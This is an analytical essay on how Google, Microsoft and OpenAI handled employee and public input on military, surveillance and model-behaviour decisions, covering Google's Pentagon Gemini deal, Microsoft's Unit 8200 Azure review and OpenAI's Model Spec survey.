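In early 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon prize contest, apparently on ethical grounds. The contest was for technology that would let people control swarms of autonomous drones by voice. Google's proposal was among the successful ones, but on 11 February, a few weeks after submitting it, the company told the government that it was dropping out. Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing". Bloomberg reported in *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) that the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to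 records its journalists had seen.

It is rare to have evidence that a company reviewed a plan and abandoned it on a known date, as Google did here. Google's 2019 progress report did not describe any project that the company's reviewers had stopped, but in this case they apparently stopped one that was going well. Google gave up little, because it had not yet won the prize and $100 million is a small sum for a company of its size. It's also possible that the official reason was true and the team was short of people.

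Google got no public credit for the decision and evidently did not want any. If the records had stayed secret, outsiders would have heard only about resourcing. Google may have kept quiet for tactical reasons. In January the Pentagon had given its AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use" terms, which let a government customer use an AI model for any purpose the law allows, so a supplier that publicized its ethical objections that winter risked a dispute with a very large customer.

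### Alex Turner's attempt to change the contract

In late February, the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, a rival AI company, for refusing those terms. By the evening of 26 February, more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed a joint letter calling for limits on military AI, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026).

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had a more elaborate plan. What follows is his version, taken from a long account he published that summer after resigning. He is angry with several of the people he names, and he withholds most of a petition he wrote and most of what was said at a private lunch, so readers cannot verify those parts.

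Turner believed that Google had learned to withstand petitions and would not much mind losing a hundred research engineers, but would mind losing one or two stars. He decided to approach Jeff Dean, by then Google's chief scientist and a leader of the project that builds Gemini, its main family of AI models. In 2018 Dean, Hassabis and DeepMind itself had signed a public pledge not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. On 9 February Turner wrote to Dean about a different grievance, the cloud services that Google sold to US immigration agencies. Dean suggested emailing Pichai, Hassabis and Thomas Kurian, the head of the cloud business. Turner did, and none of them replied, but Dean agreed to have lunch with him.

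After the threat to Anthropic, Turner urged colleagues in a DeepMind discussion channel to support the company. More than 125 of them reacted with a heart, and he approached them privately. Within a day or two, about 250 employees had signed a petition asking Dean to oppose an any-lawful-use deal. In March, Dean and a number of other Google researchers signed a legal brief backing Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. A New York Times article that Turner quotes reported that the brief reminded officials of 2018 and made some of them worry that Google would back out again, an effect he had not planned. For a few weeks, employees seem to have influenced the Pentagon's view of the deal more than their own managers' view.

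Turner expected Pichai to deflect a vague demand, so he took vacation days to write a specific one. It ran to 25 pages of contract language and oversight rules:

- The contract would rule out autonomous targeting without human control and the untargeted profiling of people, while allowing uses such as missile defence.
- A review body appointed by the chief scientist would advise on contracts in private.
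- If management overruled it, the decision would appear in a yearly report to all AI employees.
- Management could dissolve the body only after giving notice and disclosing any breaches it had found that were still unresolved.

He tried to limit the scheme's burden on the company. The cloud business would hold two of the seven seats, and a review could delay a deal by ten days at most. He also included a few provisions for Google to bargain away, such as a right of appeal to the board of Alphabet, its parent company. A legal expert on the military use of AI told him the scheme was "actually pretty good".

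The framework would have left Pichai free to sign any agreement he chose. On Arnstein's ladder that is still consultation, but unlike under Google's earlier arrangements, employees would have found out when management ignored the advice.

Turner had lunch with Dean on 17 March and proposed that he lead the review body. Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April, after a week of trying to reach Hassabis through managers, Turner messaged him directly. Hassabis told him to have two senior members of DeepMind's policy staff evaluate the framework. Turner sent it to them, heard nothing, and reminded them. One then referred him to subordinates. When he spoke to them about a week later, they seemed enthusiastic but warned that an answer would take months. He went back to the senior staff and asked them to decide, even if they concluded that Hassabis need not look at the framework again. He offered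 to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions, but the senior staff did not reply.

Several senior managers had meanwhile assured him that Google's leaders shared his concerns and would not accept terms allowing any lawful use. Late one night at the end of April, he learned from a group chat that the leaders had accepted such terms.

Turner allows that there may have been an "unknown but legitimate complication". Staff negotiating a classified contract could not have told him much, and a company with nearly 200,000 employees cannot study every proposal an employee sends to the chief executive. Turner also concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, so the framework could have changed the outcome only if Google had been willing to give up the contract. Still, a reasoned refusal would have been enough to keep a promise of internal engagement, and writing one would have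 taken somebody an afternoon. Turner seems to have done about as much as an internal critic could to earn an answer. He had raised the matter two months before the signing, avoided the press, consulted experts and made concessions to the business side.

### What Google agreed to

In the days before the agreement became public, more than 600 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified work. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), they argued that no contractual wording could guarantee how the military would use the technology, and warned of "irreparable damage to Google's reputation, business and role in the world". Turner signed, although he thought a ban on all classified work was the wrong limit.

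News of the deal broke on 27 and 28 April. The journalist Beatrice Nolan and others have described its main terms:

- The Pentagon may use Gemini on its classified networks for any lawful purpose.
- Google's technology "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons that lack proper human supervision.
- Google has no right to veto particular uses.
- Google will adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request.

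The wording "should not" matters because it can express a hope rather than an obligation. A landlord can act on a lease that says the tenant must not hold parties, but not on a statement that the flat should not be used for them. Experts told Nolan that Google's wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. The clause is therefore not a binding limit, meaning a restriction that someone other than the company's current management can enforce. Google's management could not enforce it either.

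Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the legal research organisation LawAI, reads the contract's later clause on filters as requiring Google to remove a safeguard that prevents the government from doing something lawful. Suppose an official buys location records from data brokers and asks Gemini to build profiles of everyone who attended a series of protests, and Gemini refuses because Google trained it to. Legal experts consulted by Nolan believe that existing law allows agencies to feed purchased data to AI systems in this way, although the result amounts to mass surveillance of Americans. On Bullock's reading, the "should not" clause would discourage the profiling, but the filters clause would oblige Google to help with it.

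Bullock and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, found Google's terms weaker than those in OpenAI's earlier agreement. Bullock thought OpenAI had at least obtained some contractual guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance. He added that OpenAI had disclosed only part of its contract, so undisclosed clauses might undo the guarantee.

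Stricter wording might not have achieved much, because Google would have had trouble checking whether the Pentagon was following it. Managers reassured staff that the military would have access to Gemini only through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model. Ordinarily those requests go to Google's own computers, where the company can check them for abuse. Turner guesses that for classified work Google installs the model inside a government facility with no connection to its own network. If he is right, Google will not see how the Pentagon uses Gemini unless someone there tells it.

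That undermines what was left of the principles. Google has promised to proceed only where the benefits substantially outweigh the risks, but Turner points out that it cannot weigh uses it does not know about. It also cannot easily adapt as it learns, because if Gemini made a grave error in a military operation, the engineers best placed to correct it might never hear of it.

The 2025 post's distinction between custom and general-purpose technology offers one explanation for why Google abandoned a drone contest in February but signed the Pentagon agreement in April. A reviewer can object to a system for steering drone swarms because its use is obvious. But Gemini can be used to summarise a supply manifest or to help choose a target, and an any-lawful-use contract doesn't require anyone to tell the reviewer which. An ethics review that looks at one project at a time will probably catch deals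 for custom systems far more often than deals for general-purpose ones, even if the general-purpose deals do more harm.

A Google DeepMind researcher who spoke to Nolan anonymously did not expect Gemini to run on weapons soon, because current models are too slow and too large to fit in a drone. The researcher was more worried that once companies have handed over general-purpose AI with few conditions, they will find it hard to impose conditions on more capable systems.

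### Google's side

Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military and would continue to. The anonymous researcher said the closest thing to a response to the letter was an internal memo on responsible AI and military partnerships, which did not acknowledge the agreement. The researcher added that many colleagues did not know Google had been negotiating with the Pentagon or had signed anything. Google's practice in informing employees about its military work had hardly changed in the eight years since Project Maven, which most of them had learned about from a colleague rather than from management.

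Google can point to its review process. It describes its AI governance as "multi-layered", with testing before a product's release and human experts overseeing its most advanced systems, and the drone contest suggests that some of these safeguards work. Google can also argue that it had little choice. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms, and when Anthropic refused them, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered defence contractors to stop using its products. Google had much more government business to lose than Anthropic.

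According to Turner, Hassabis told employees that Google's AI principles "haven't changed". Taken literally, this is false. The 2018 text had a section headed "AI applications we will not pursue", Hassabis co-signed the announcement of a version without it, and Google wrote in 2026 that it had updated the principles. More generously, Hassabis may mean that the cost-benefit test is the real principle, and that the old prohibitions were conclusions drawn from it, which Google may revise when circumstances change. But in that case the principles only ever committed Google to using its judgment, whereas Pichai had called them "concrete standards".

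Hassabis once tried to give DeepMind a partly independent legal structure within Google, but Pichai refused. Hassabis has since concluded that a governance board would probably fail at the critical moment, and that it is better to take part in decisions and have the trust of the others involved. He may be right about boards, but the same objection applies to his own influence. Turner asks what it produced in this case, where the contract contains no binding concession to the people who had raised ethical concerns. Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but an outsider could not know.

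The best argument for the agreement is democratic accountability. If a few technology companies wrote their own rules of war into their software licences, executives such as Pichai, whom voters cannot remove, would be deciding matters that belong to elected officials and the courts. Employees who want the company to defer to the public ought to find this argument at least partly persuasive, because Congress and the president represent many more people than the signatories of a letter do.

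The argument is harder to accept because "lawful" is not a clear standard. The Pentagon makes the first judgment about what is lawful, often in secret, and Congress has not yet legislated for much of what AI makes possible. Declining to sell something is also different from dictating policy. The government could still build its drone swarms after Google left the contest, and nobody suggested that the company had taken over the role of Congress. Google could have accepted the authority of elected governments and still chosen which work to do for them, as it had said it would in 2018.

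### Why employees had less leverage than in 2018

The letter to Pichai eventually gathered around a thousand signatures, according to the anonymous researcher. That is about one in 200 Alphabet employees. Nearly 5,000 people had signed the letter against Maven, when the company was roughly half the size, so the earlier protest was proportionally about ten times as large.

Part of the decline is due to the job market. Laura Nolan, the engineer who resigned over Maven, told Beatrice Nolan that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened technology workers' position, and that companies hoped AI might replace some of them. Google had also closed the internal channels that helped the Maven protest spread. The April letter reached people late, and some employees did not know it existed because hardly anyone inside the company was discussing the deal.

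The stakes for management had changed even more. One DeepMind researcher said employees' leverage had never been very direct, and had worked by "making the cost to continue these controversial projects high enough" that Google gave up. The Maven contract was small enough that a dozen resignations and some bad headlines could plausibly outweigh it. In 2026, employees were applying less pressure, and refusing the Pentagon agreement might have put Google's whole relationship with the federal government at risk. Turner had warned managers in March that the company was also exposed to antitrust action by the same government.

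Turner's theory was that a few irreplaceable researchers still had the power that employees as a group had lost. It remains untested because, as far as anyone outside Google knows, none of those researchers threatened to leave before the company signed the agreement. Dean left in August, but no public evidence connects his departure to the agreement.

### Resignations

René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android's security, resigned over the deal and said, "Management has lost its moral compass." He was the only other person Turner knew of who had left because of it. In an essay called *Trust is not Governance*, Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist who was still at DeepMind when Turner published his account, reached a conclusion similar to Turner's about Hassabis's seat at the table.

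Sofia Liguori's resignation had the clearest effect. She was a research engineer in London who worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) describes her earlier attempts to raise concerns internally. She first objected to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. When she returned from maternity leave in August 2025, she wrote to her team about it and asked to discuss it at a meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles in internal channels. She says those containing the word "genocide" were removed for breaking a rule against "aggressive language".

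Liguori's team existed to find beneficial uses of AI, and she asked whether the company's other contracts undid the benefit. It is not obvious which team could discuss that question if hers could not, although a company can reasonably keep political arguments out of a team meeting about power grids.

Liguori signed the letter to Pichai in April. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she stopped working the day after news of the Pentagon agreement, using up sick leave and holiday. She formally resigned on 20 October. She also published her employment contract, which barred her from disparaging the company for life.

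Other researchers argued that the clause could suppress warnings about dangerous AI as well as complaints about military work, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). In early November, about two weeks after Liguori's resignation, an executive told UK staff that Google would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticised the company. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reported that Google had also changed new recruits' contracts, though researchers were still demanding changes to existing ones. By December the company was considering amending those too.

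This is the one clear case in these two years of Google changing its conduct because an employee objected. Breese's account leaves little doubt about the cause, since Liguori had broken the clause in public and Google would have had to sue her or let it go. The concession cost Google almost no revenue, but it could help outsiders considerably, because they depend on former employees for much of what they know about the company. Until Google rewrites the old contracts, critics are relying on an executive's assurance that a later executive could withdraw.

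### The union request

In May 2026 DeepMind staff in London tried to obtain a kind of influence that management could not withdraw at will. They asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Nolan (2026), in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, lists what they wanted:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by the US Defense Department and the Israeli military;
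- the return of the 2018 commitment on weapons and surveillance;
- an independent ethics oversight body;
- an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds.

The CWU announced that 98% of its members at DeepMind had voted for the request. The vote shows that the union's members were united, but it is little evidence of what the rest of the London staff thought, since they had not voted. One researcher hoped for a seat in the ethics review or even on Alphabet's board. Either would rank much higher on Arnstein's ladder than anything Google had offered since 2018, particularly if the unions held the seat by right.

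On 20 May, Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a state-backed conciliation service. Under British rules, this gave the two sides 20 working days to negotiate, which they could extend. If they failed to agree, the unions could ask the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent public body, to impose recognition, as Reuters explained in *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). The Communication Workers Union called the talks "an historic first" in *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026).

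A Google DeepMind spokesperson described the request as one to bargain "on pay, hours and holiday", in a statement carried by Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). None of the workers' four demands was about pay, hours or holiday. What a union may bargain over has since become the main dispute. According to two employees interviewed for *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), the company's legal position is that a union may negotiate over matters such as holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts or technologies its members work on.

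Google has given another union, Prospect, access to its UK offices to recruit members, after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*). The decision is therefore better evidence of the law's effect than of the company's openness.

At the beginning of December 2026, about 1,200 DeepMind employees in London were expecting a ballot on union recognition soon. The organisers hoped that more than half would vote, and they thought the company needed its staff. DeepMind had not laid anyone off in years, and experienced AI researchers are hard to replace. The organisers also told Steinhorn that managers had become more hesitant about opposing the union since Liguori's disclosures. If the staff vote yes, Google will have to negotiate with them, but not about the Pentagon agreement if its legal position holds.

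## Microsoft's review of the Israeli military's use of its cloud

Microsoft's standard terms of service still prohibit customers from using its products for the mass surveillance of civilians. Google deleted a rule of this kind in 2025. In September 2025, Microsoft enforced its rule against the Israeli military by disabling cloud and AI services for one unit, four months after announcing that it had found no evidence of any violation.

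Microsoft has also made something close to a humility pledge. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, describes a human rights programme under which the company consults outsiders, "including vulnerable populations or their trusted representatives", and refines its approach as it learns.

### The first review

In February 2025 the Associated Press (AP) reported that the Israeli military's use of commercial AI products had risen nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The military was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to transcribe and translate phone calls and text messages gathered through mass surveillance. It could then check the results against its own AI targeting systems. AP had also seen internal Microsoft data that tied several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200, an Israeli signals intelligence unit, according to SecurityWeek's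 *Microsoft Reduces Israel’s Access to Cloud and AI Products*.

Microsoft (2025) responded in mid-May with an unsigned statement. It said that it had carried out an internal review in response to concerns from employees and the public, and had hired an outside firm to establish further facts. According to the statement, the reviewers interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents, and found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Microsoft's technology to target or harm people in Gaza, or that Israel's defence ministry had broken the terms of service. Microsoft conceded that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

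Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025), in *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war*, noted that Microsoft had not named the outside firm or released its report. Microsoft also would not say whether the reviewers had spoken to the Israeli military. Cindy Cohn, director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed "a little bit of transparency" but found the statement hard to reconcile with events on the ground.

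### The leaked documents

On 6 August The Guardian and two partner outlets reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. They had obtained internal Microsoft documents and interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. One of the partners published its own version, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, with these details:

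- In late 2021 the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won his support for a separate area within Azure.
- The unit told Microsoft that it intended to move up to 70% of its data there, including secret material. Israeli sources described the goal as storing "a million calls an hour".
- By July 2025 the Israeli military had about 11,500 terabytes on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands, equivalent to some 200 million hours of audio. The documents did not show how much of this belonged to Unit 8200.
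- Microsoft expected the partnership to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.
- Three intelligence sources said that the unit had used the recordings to plan air strikes in Gaza. Several sources said that the project had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks.

Microsoft replied that it had worked with the unit on cybersecurity and had not known about any surveillance of civilians. It also said that Nadella had attended only ten minutes of the meeting. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data.

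On 15 August Microsoft opened a second review because The Guardian had raised "additional and precise allegations". It hired the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from a consulting firm, and promised to publish the factual findings.

### Why the first review missed what the second found

The second team worked from Microsoft's own business records. *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, a message to staff from the company's president, Brad Smith, lists financial statements, internal documents, emails and other messages. The reviewers did not open anything the ministry had stored, because Microsoft promises its customers not to in this type of investigation.

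Microsoft had promised not to look at its customers' content, so Covington could not play a recording to find out whose voice was on it. It could still read what Microsoft's staff had written to each other about the ministry's account, and see how much storage the ministry was using, in which country, and which AI services it ran.

The promise is well justified, because hospitals and opposition parties also keep files on Azure. But it does not explain why the first review failed, since the second succeeded under the same restriction. The blind spots Microsoft had admitted in May do not explain the failure either, because the recordings were reportedly in Microsoft's own data centres.

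The choice of witnesses is a more likely cause. Arab News, relaying The Guardian, reported that the May finding relied on assurances from Microsoft's staff in Israel. Senior executives in the United States had begun to doubt those assurances and wondered whether some employees felt more loyalty to their country than to the company. Several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it. Employees with Israeli security clearances may also have been legally barred from telling headquarters what they knew. Microsoft has not confirmed either explanation, but it later promised to re-examine how it manages security clearances outside the United States.

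The reviewers' question may also have been too narrow in the first review, which is what Jasanoff meant by a failure of framing. In May Microsoft emphasised whether its technology had harmed people, and said its terms forbade harmful or unlawful uses. It first mentioned the ban on storing data from mass surveillance in August. If reviewers had asked an engineer about air strikes, he could honestly have said that he knew nothing, but he would have had more trouble explaining why an intelligence unit needed so much storage for audio files.

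Smith thanked The Guardian and said that its sources outside Microsoft "had information we could not access" because of the privacy commitments. This is true of the Israeli intelligence officers, but the leaked documents were Microsoft's own. AP had also linked Azure to Unit 8200 and to mass surveillance three months before Microsoft announced the result of its first review. If Microsoft had searched its files more thoroughly in the spring, it would probably have found much of what Covington found in the autumn.

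### The cut-off

On 25 September Smith told employees that the review, though unfinished, had found evidence supporting "elements" of The Guardian's report. The evidence included the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some of a ministry unit's subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. It had given the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms.

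Microsoft would not tell AP whether the unit was Unit 8200. SecurityWeek reported that the company also would not explain how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance to one of the hundreds of other Azure subscriptions the military controls.

The decision changed Microsoft's conduct, but its cost to the company is hard to estimate. Losing the whole partnership would have cost hundreds of millions of dollars by Microsoft's own forecast. However, The American Israelite's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli military unit over mass surveillance allegations* cites a Guardian report that Unit 8200 had quickly moved its recordings off the Dutch servers after the August article, reportedly to Amazon's cloud. If so, Microsoft was already losing the storage revenue when it disabled the account. The decision probably had little effect on the surveillance. An Israeli security official told AP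 that the military would suffer "no damage" to its operational capabilities.

Microsoft could act because its terms contained a specific prohibition and it had kept the technical ability to withdraw the service. Google has neither an enforceable prohibition nor a veto in its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, cited the episode as evidence that companies can use such "kill switches" to limit state surveillance. Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler of the Israel Democracy Institute warned in Globes' *Microsoft president* that cloud companies were becoming "de facto regulators of countries". Her worry resembles the democratic argument for Google's agreement, that executives should not overrule elected governments, but it has less force here because Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank do not vote for the government that was recording their calls.

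### Protest, the press and the leak

Microsoft employees had been campaigning against the contracts since 2024 through a group called No Azure for Apartheid. They held a vigil at headquarters, then interrupted the company's 50th anniversary celebration in April 2025 and Nadella's speech at a conference in May. In the week after Microsoft opened the second review, the group occupied parts of the headquarters campus for two days. On 26 August, seven people held a sit-in inside Smith's office.

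A year after these protests, Hossam Nasr, an organiser whom Microsoft had dismissed in 2024, called the cut-off "validation that direct action works", in KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026). The dates only partly support his claim. The encampment and the sit-in came too late to cause the second review, although they may have hastened the decision in September. The earlier protests probably helped bring about the first review, since Microsoft cited employees' concerns as well as media reports, but that review cleared the company.

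The Guardian's investigation was probably indispensable. Microsoft had heard its employees' objections for a year, and it reopened the matter nine days after journalists published specific facts. Those facts came largely from the leak, and nobody has publicly identified the leaker. If the leaker was an employee, the most effective internal engagement in this case was unauthorised. Without the protests, though, fewer people inside the company would have been likely to notice if Smith ignored the report.

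Microsoft had other reasons to act. In July, 60 investors had asked it to review how it monitors customers who misuse AI, though their $80 million in shares was a tiny fraction of the company. Legal risk may have mattered more. +972 Magazine quotes a 2022 opinion in which Israel's justice ministry warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services. The ministry added that the Netherlands, where most of the data was stored, was preparing similar legislation.

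### The dismissals

Microsoft dismissed four employees in the two days after the sit-in. Its statement on the first two, which GeekWire printed, cited "serious breaches of company policies and our code of conduct". It said one had joined an "unlawful break-in at the executive offices" and other demonstrations, and that police had arrested her on the premises twice. It said the other had taken part in the break-in and been arrested afterwards. No Azure for Apartheid identified the two as Anna Hattle and Riki Fameli.

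The next day the company dismissed Nisreen Jaradat and Julius Shan, again for violating its policies, and said the protests had created "significant safety concerns". Rosenblatt reported in *Microsoft fires 2 more workers as conflict over Israel ties intensifies* that both had joined the sit-in, but The Times of Israel's *Microsoft fires 4 workers for on-site protests over company’s ties to Israel* connects them with the encampment. The Times of Israel's account seems more likely, because Smith counted only two current employees among the seven people in his office.

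Smith also accused the protesters of blocking people from entering and of hiding phones under furniture as listening devices. The group said some protesters had dropped their phones in scuffles with security and police.

Few employers would tolerate employees occupying the president's office, so these dismissals alone are weak evidence that Microsoft was punishing employees for their opinions. Smith said that the company would not retaliate against employees who used internal messaging appropriately, sent petitions or protested in public spaces. He argued that actions such as the sit-in were "not necessary in order to get us to pay attention" and distracted from a real dialogue with employee groups, including groups aligned with Israelis and with Palestinians.

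The dismissed workers disputed this. They told Rosenblatt that executives had not responded to emails, petitions and other internal appeals, and Jaradat displayed a scroll with what she said were the names of 2,000 employees who had signed. Microsoft's May statement could count as a response, but it was wrong on the point that mattered most to the petitioners. When Microsoft corrected it in September, it thanked The Guardian. In the same message, Smith acknowledged that many employees cared about the topic, but he did not say they had been right about any of it.

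### The changes Microsoft announced

On 4 June 2026 Microsoft announced that the inquiry was complete, and listed five areas in which it would follow suggestions from Covington and ideas of its own:

1. A stronger human rights check before it signs contracts connected with national security.
2. A review of how it oversees employees' security clearances in certain countries outside the United States.
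3. Periodic reviews of its policies on acceptable use and national security, and of how they apply when a project grows or political conditions change.
4. More training on what the policies mean in practice, and on when to escalate a question.
5. More ways for employees to raise concerns about how the company develops or deploys technology. Through a section of its internal reporting portal called Trusted Technology Review, they can do so anonymously.

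According to GeekWire, Smith had announced the first and last of these in a memo on 5 November 2025, so they were a response more to the scandal's first months than to the completed inquiry.

The measures match what went wrong. A check before signing might not have caught the Unit 8200 project, because it grew out of an existing customer relationship, but reviewers making periodic checks could have asked why that customer suddenly needed a separate area for most of its data. The review of clearances addresses staff who may have known about the project and not disclosed it. An engineer with doubts about the audio files could now report them anonymously, under a policy against retaliation.

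Microsoft still makes the decisions at every stage, though. Its staff run the portal and decide where a report goes. It did not promise to tell employees how many concerns they had raised or how many contracts it had refused, and nobody outside the company can enforce the new checks. Because it will continue to respect the privacy of customers' content, it will still depend on employees and journalists to learn what a customer is storing.

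### What Microsoft published, and what continues

Microsoft barely kept its promise to publish the factual findings. By May 2026 it had released nothing beyond Smith's message, although Covington had reportedly finished. In Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud*, rights groups complained about the delay and said that Microsoft had not answered their earlier questions. The June document is Microsoft's summary of Covington's report, which remains unpublished. Its findings section repeats the two facts from September, the Dutch storage and the AI services, and adds that the factual findings "remain the same".

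The summary omits which unit lost its services, how much data it had stored, and who at Microsoft knew. In August 2025 Smith said that some of The Guardian's information was false and some true, but Microsoft has not explained which. The summary also does not explain why the first review failed or mention any interviews with Palestinians, though a programme that consults "vulnerable populations" might have been expected to hear from them.

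Microsoft has been more forthcoming before. In 2020 Covington audited AnyVision, an Israeli face-recognition company in which Microsoft had invested, and found that the evidence did not support claims that its technology powered mass surveillance in the West Bank. *Joint statement by Microsoft & AnyVision* (2020), published by Microsoft's venture fund M12, included what it called a complete summary of the findings. Microsoft sold its stake anyway. Microsoft therefore already knew Covington from the earlier audit, which does not discredit the firm's work but is a reason to want the full report.

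The inquiry may have had consequences that Microsoft has not acknowledged. In May 2026 Alon Haimovich, the head of its Israeli subsidiary, announced his departure. Microsoft's *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* (2026) praises his record of growth. But Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that he left after global management investigated the subsidiary's work with the defence ministry, and that Microsoft had put its French subsidiary in charge of the Israeli one. If that is right, Microsoft held a senior manager responsible, which would be stronger evidence of learning than most of the five measures. Outsiders could not use this evidence to judge the company, however, and EFF objected that "we shouldn't have to infer the connection".

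Microsoft still does other business with the Israeli military. It says it provides the defence ministry with software, professional services, cloud services and AI, including language translation. AP had reported in February 2025 that the military used Azure to translate intercepted messages. It would be hard to tell from business records alone whether a translation job involved a supply order or a private phone call. Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups had asked Microsoft to suspend any business that contributes to serious abuses, a much broader demand than ending one unit's access. In May 2026 JNS, a news service covering Israel, reported that the ministry would probably seek to renew key contracts later that year on a reduced scale.

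On 7 December 2026, the day before Microsoft's annual shareholder meeting, a coalition of legal groups again asked for the full findings and for an independent investigation of all Microsoft's Israeli government contracts (Tech Justice Law, *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services*, 2026). The same day, two other groups asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate a different use of Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands. They allege that the servers support an app through which Palestinians must request Israeli permits to work, travel for medical care or visit family (Anadolu, *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*). Their evidence again consists of internal Microsoft records from a whistleblower, which Amnesty International's technical staff have examined.

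## OpenAI's public consultations and expert advisers

In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that "no single person or institution" should define how an ideal AI behaves for everyone. The statement introduced the results of a survey in which about 1,000 people judged sample chatbot responses. OpenAI asked for opinions before it revised its rules, whereas Microsoft began its second review of its Israeli contracts only after journalists had published leaked documents. OpenAI had also been paying for research on how to gather such opinions for two years.

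### The grants for democratic inputs

OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten grants of $100,000 each from the company's nonprofit for experiments in setting up a democratic process to decide which rules AI systems should follow, within the limits of the law. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reported nearly 1,000 applicants.

One winning team, Collective Dialogues, found that 85% of its participants supported a clause under which a policy should be "expanded on and updated regularly" as new issues arose and people understood AI better. Rappler reported that people who took part in a deliberation on AI policy became more likely to think the public could help guide AI's behaviour.

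The grants funded prototypes but gave the public no say over any model in use. OpenAI then set up Collective Alignment, a team of researchers and engineers, to bring the prototypes into its own work.

### The survey on the Model Spec

The Model Spec, a long public document that sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave, was the obvious place to apply public opinion. It contains rules, examples of good and bad answers, and a hierarchy that determines which instructions take priority when they conflict. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which accompanied a revision in February 2025, mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment*, published in August 2025, describes how the survey worked.

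The participants lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All had to read English, though they could write in their own language. They did not read the Model Spec. Each participant looked at 5 to 20 requests that a user might make, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the rankings. OpenAI chose these requests because people could reasonably disagree about the best answer. Participants also rated a list of criteria for a good response and could add their own.

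OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. Where this "Model Spec Ranker" and the participants disagreed, the researchers looked for a rule that might need changing. They tried two methods:

- In the automated method, a model studied the disagreements, proposed new wording, and tested whether the ranker agreed with people more often when it used that wording.
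- In the other, a researcher read the answers and proposed a change. A model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported it, contradicted it or did not address it.

The researcher noticed things the automated method missed. In one conversation, for instance, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognise an indirect expression of suicidal intent.

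Participants agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. OpenAI took this as a sign that the public largely supported its rules, but the figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The company had chosen the requests, and a different selection would have produced a different number. The ranker had also learned from human preference data before the study began, as OpenAI acknowledged, so some of its agreement with participants may have come from that training rather than from the Model Spec.

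OpenAI staff then reviewed every proposal against safety policy, practical constraints and product changes already under way. They were less likely to change rules that stood higher in the hierarchy. OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views. This process counts as consultation on Arnstein's ladder, although, unusually, software processed some of the participants' input.

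### One change, from answer to text

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary, describes one change OpenAI adopted, which clarified its rule on political persuasion. For example, a user might ask for an essay in favour of banning abortion, written for no particular audience. A participant might rank a response that provides the essay highest and a refusal lowest, explaining that people should be able to get help with an argument whatever their politics.

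The existing rule favored her position but did not fully settle the matter. The April version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allowed "general persuasive political content", including content for or against a particular politician, party or campaign. That permission did not mention issues such as abortion, which appeared only in an example of forbidden targeting. A cautious model might have hesitated over such issues, and a researcher could reasonably have proposed clearer wording.

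The 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allows political content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience", regardless of topic or subject, so the user would get the essay. Both versions forbid a letter designed to persuade 32-year-old Black men of the same view, because it targets a demographic group.

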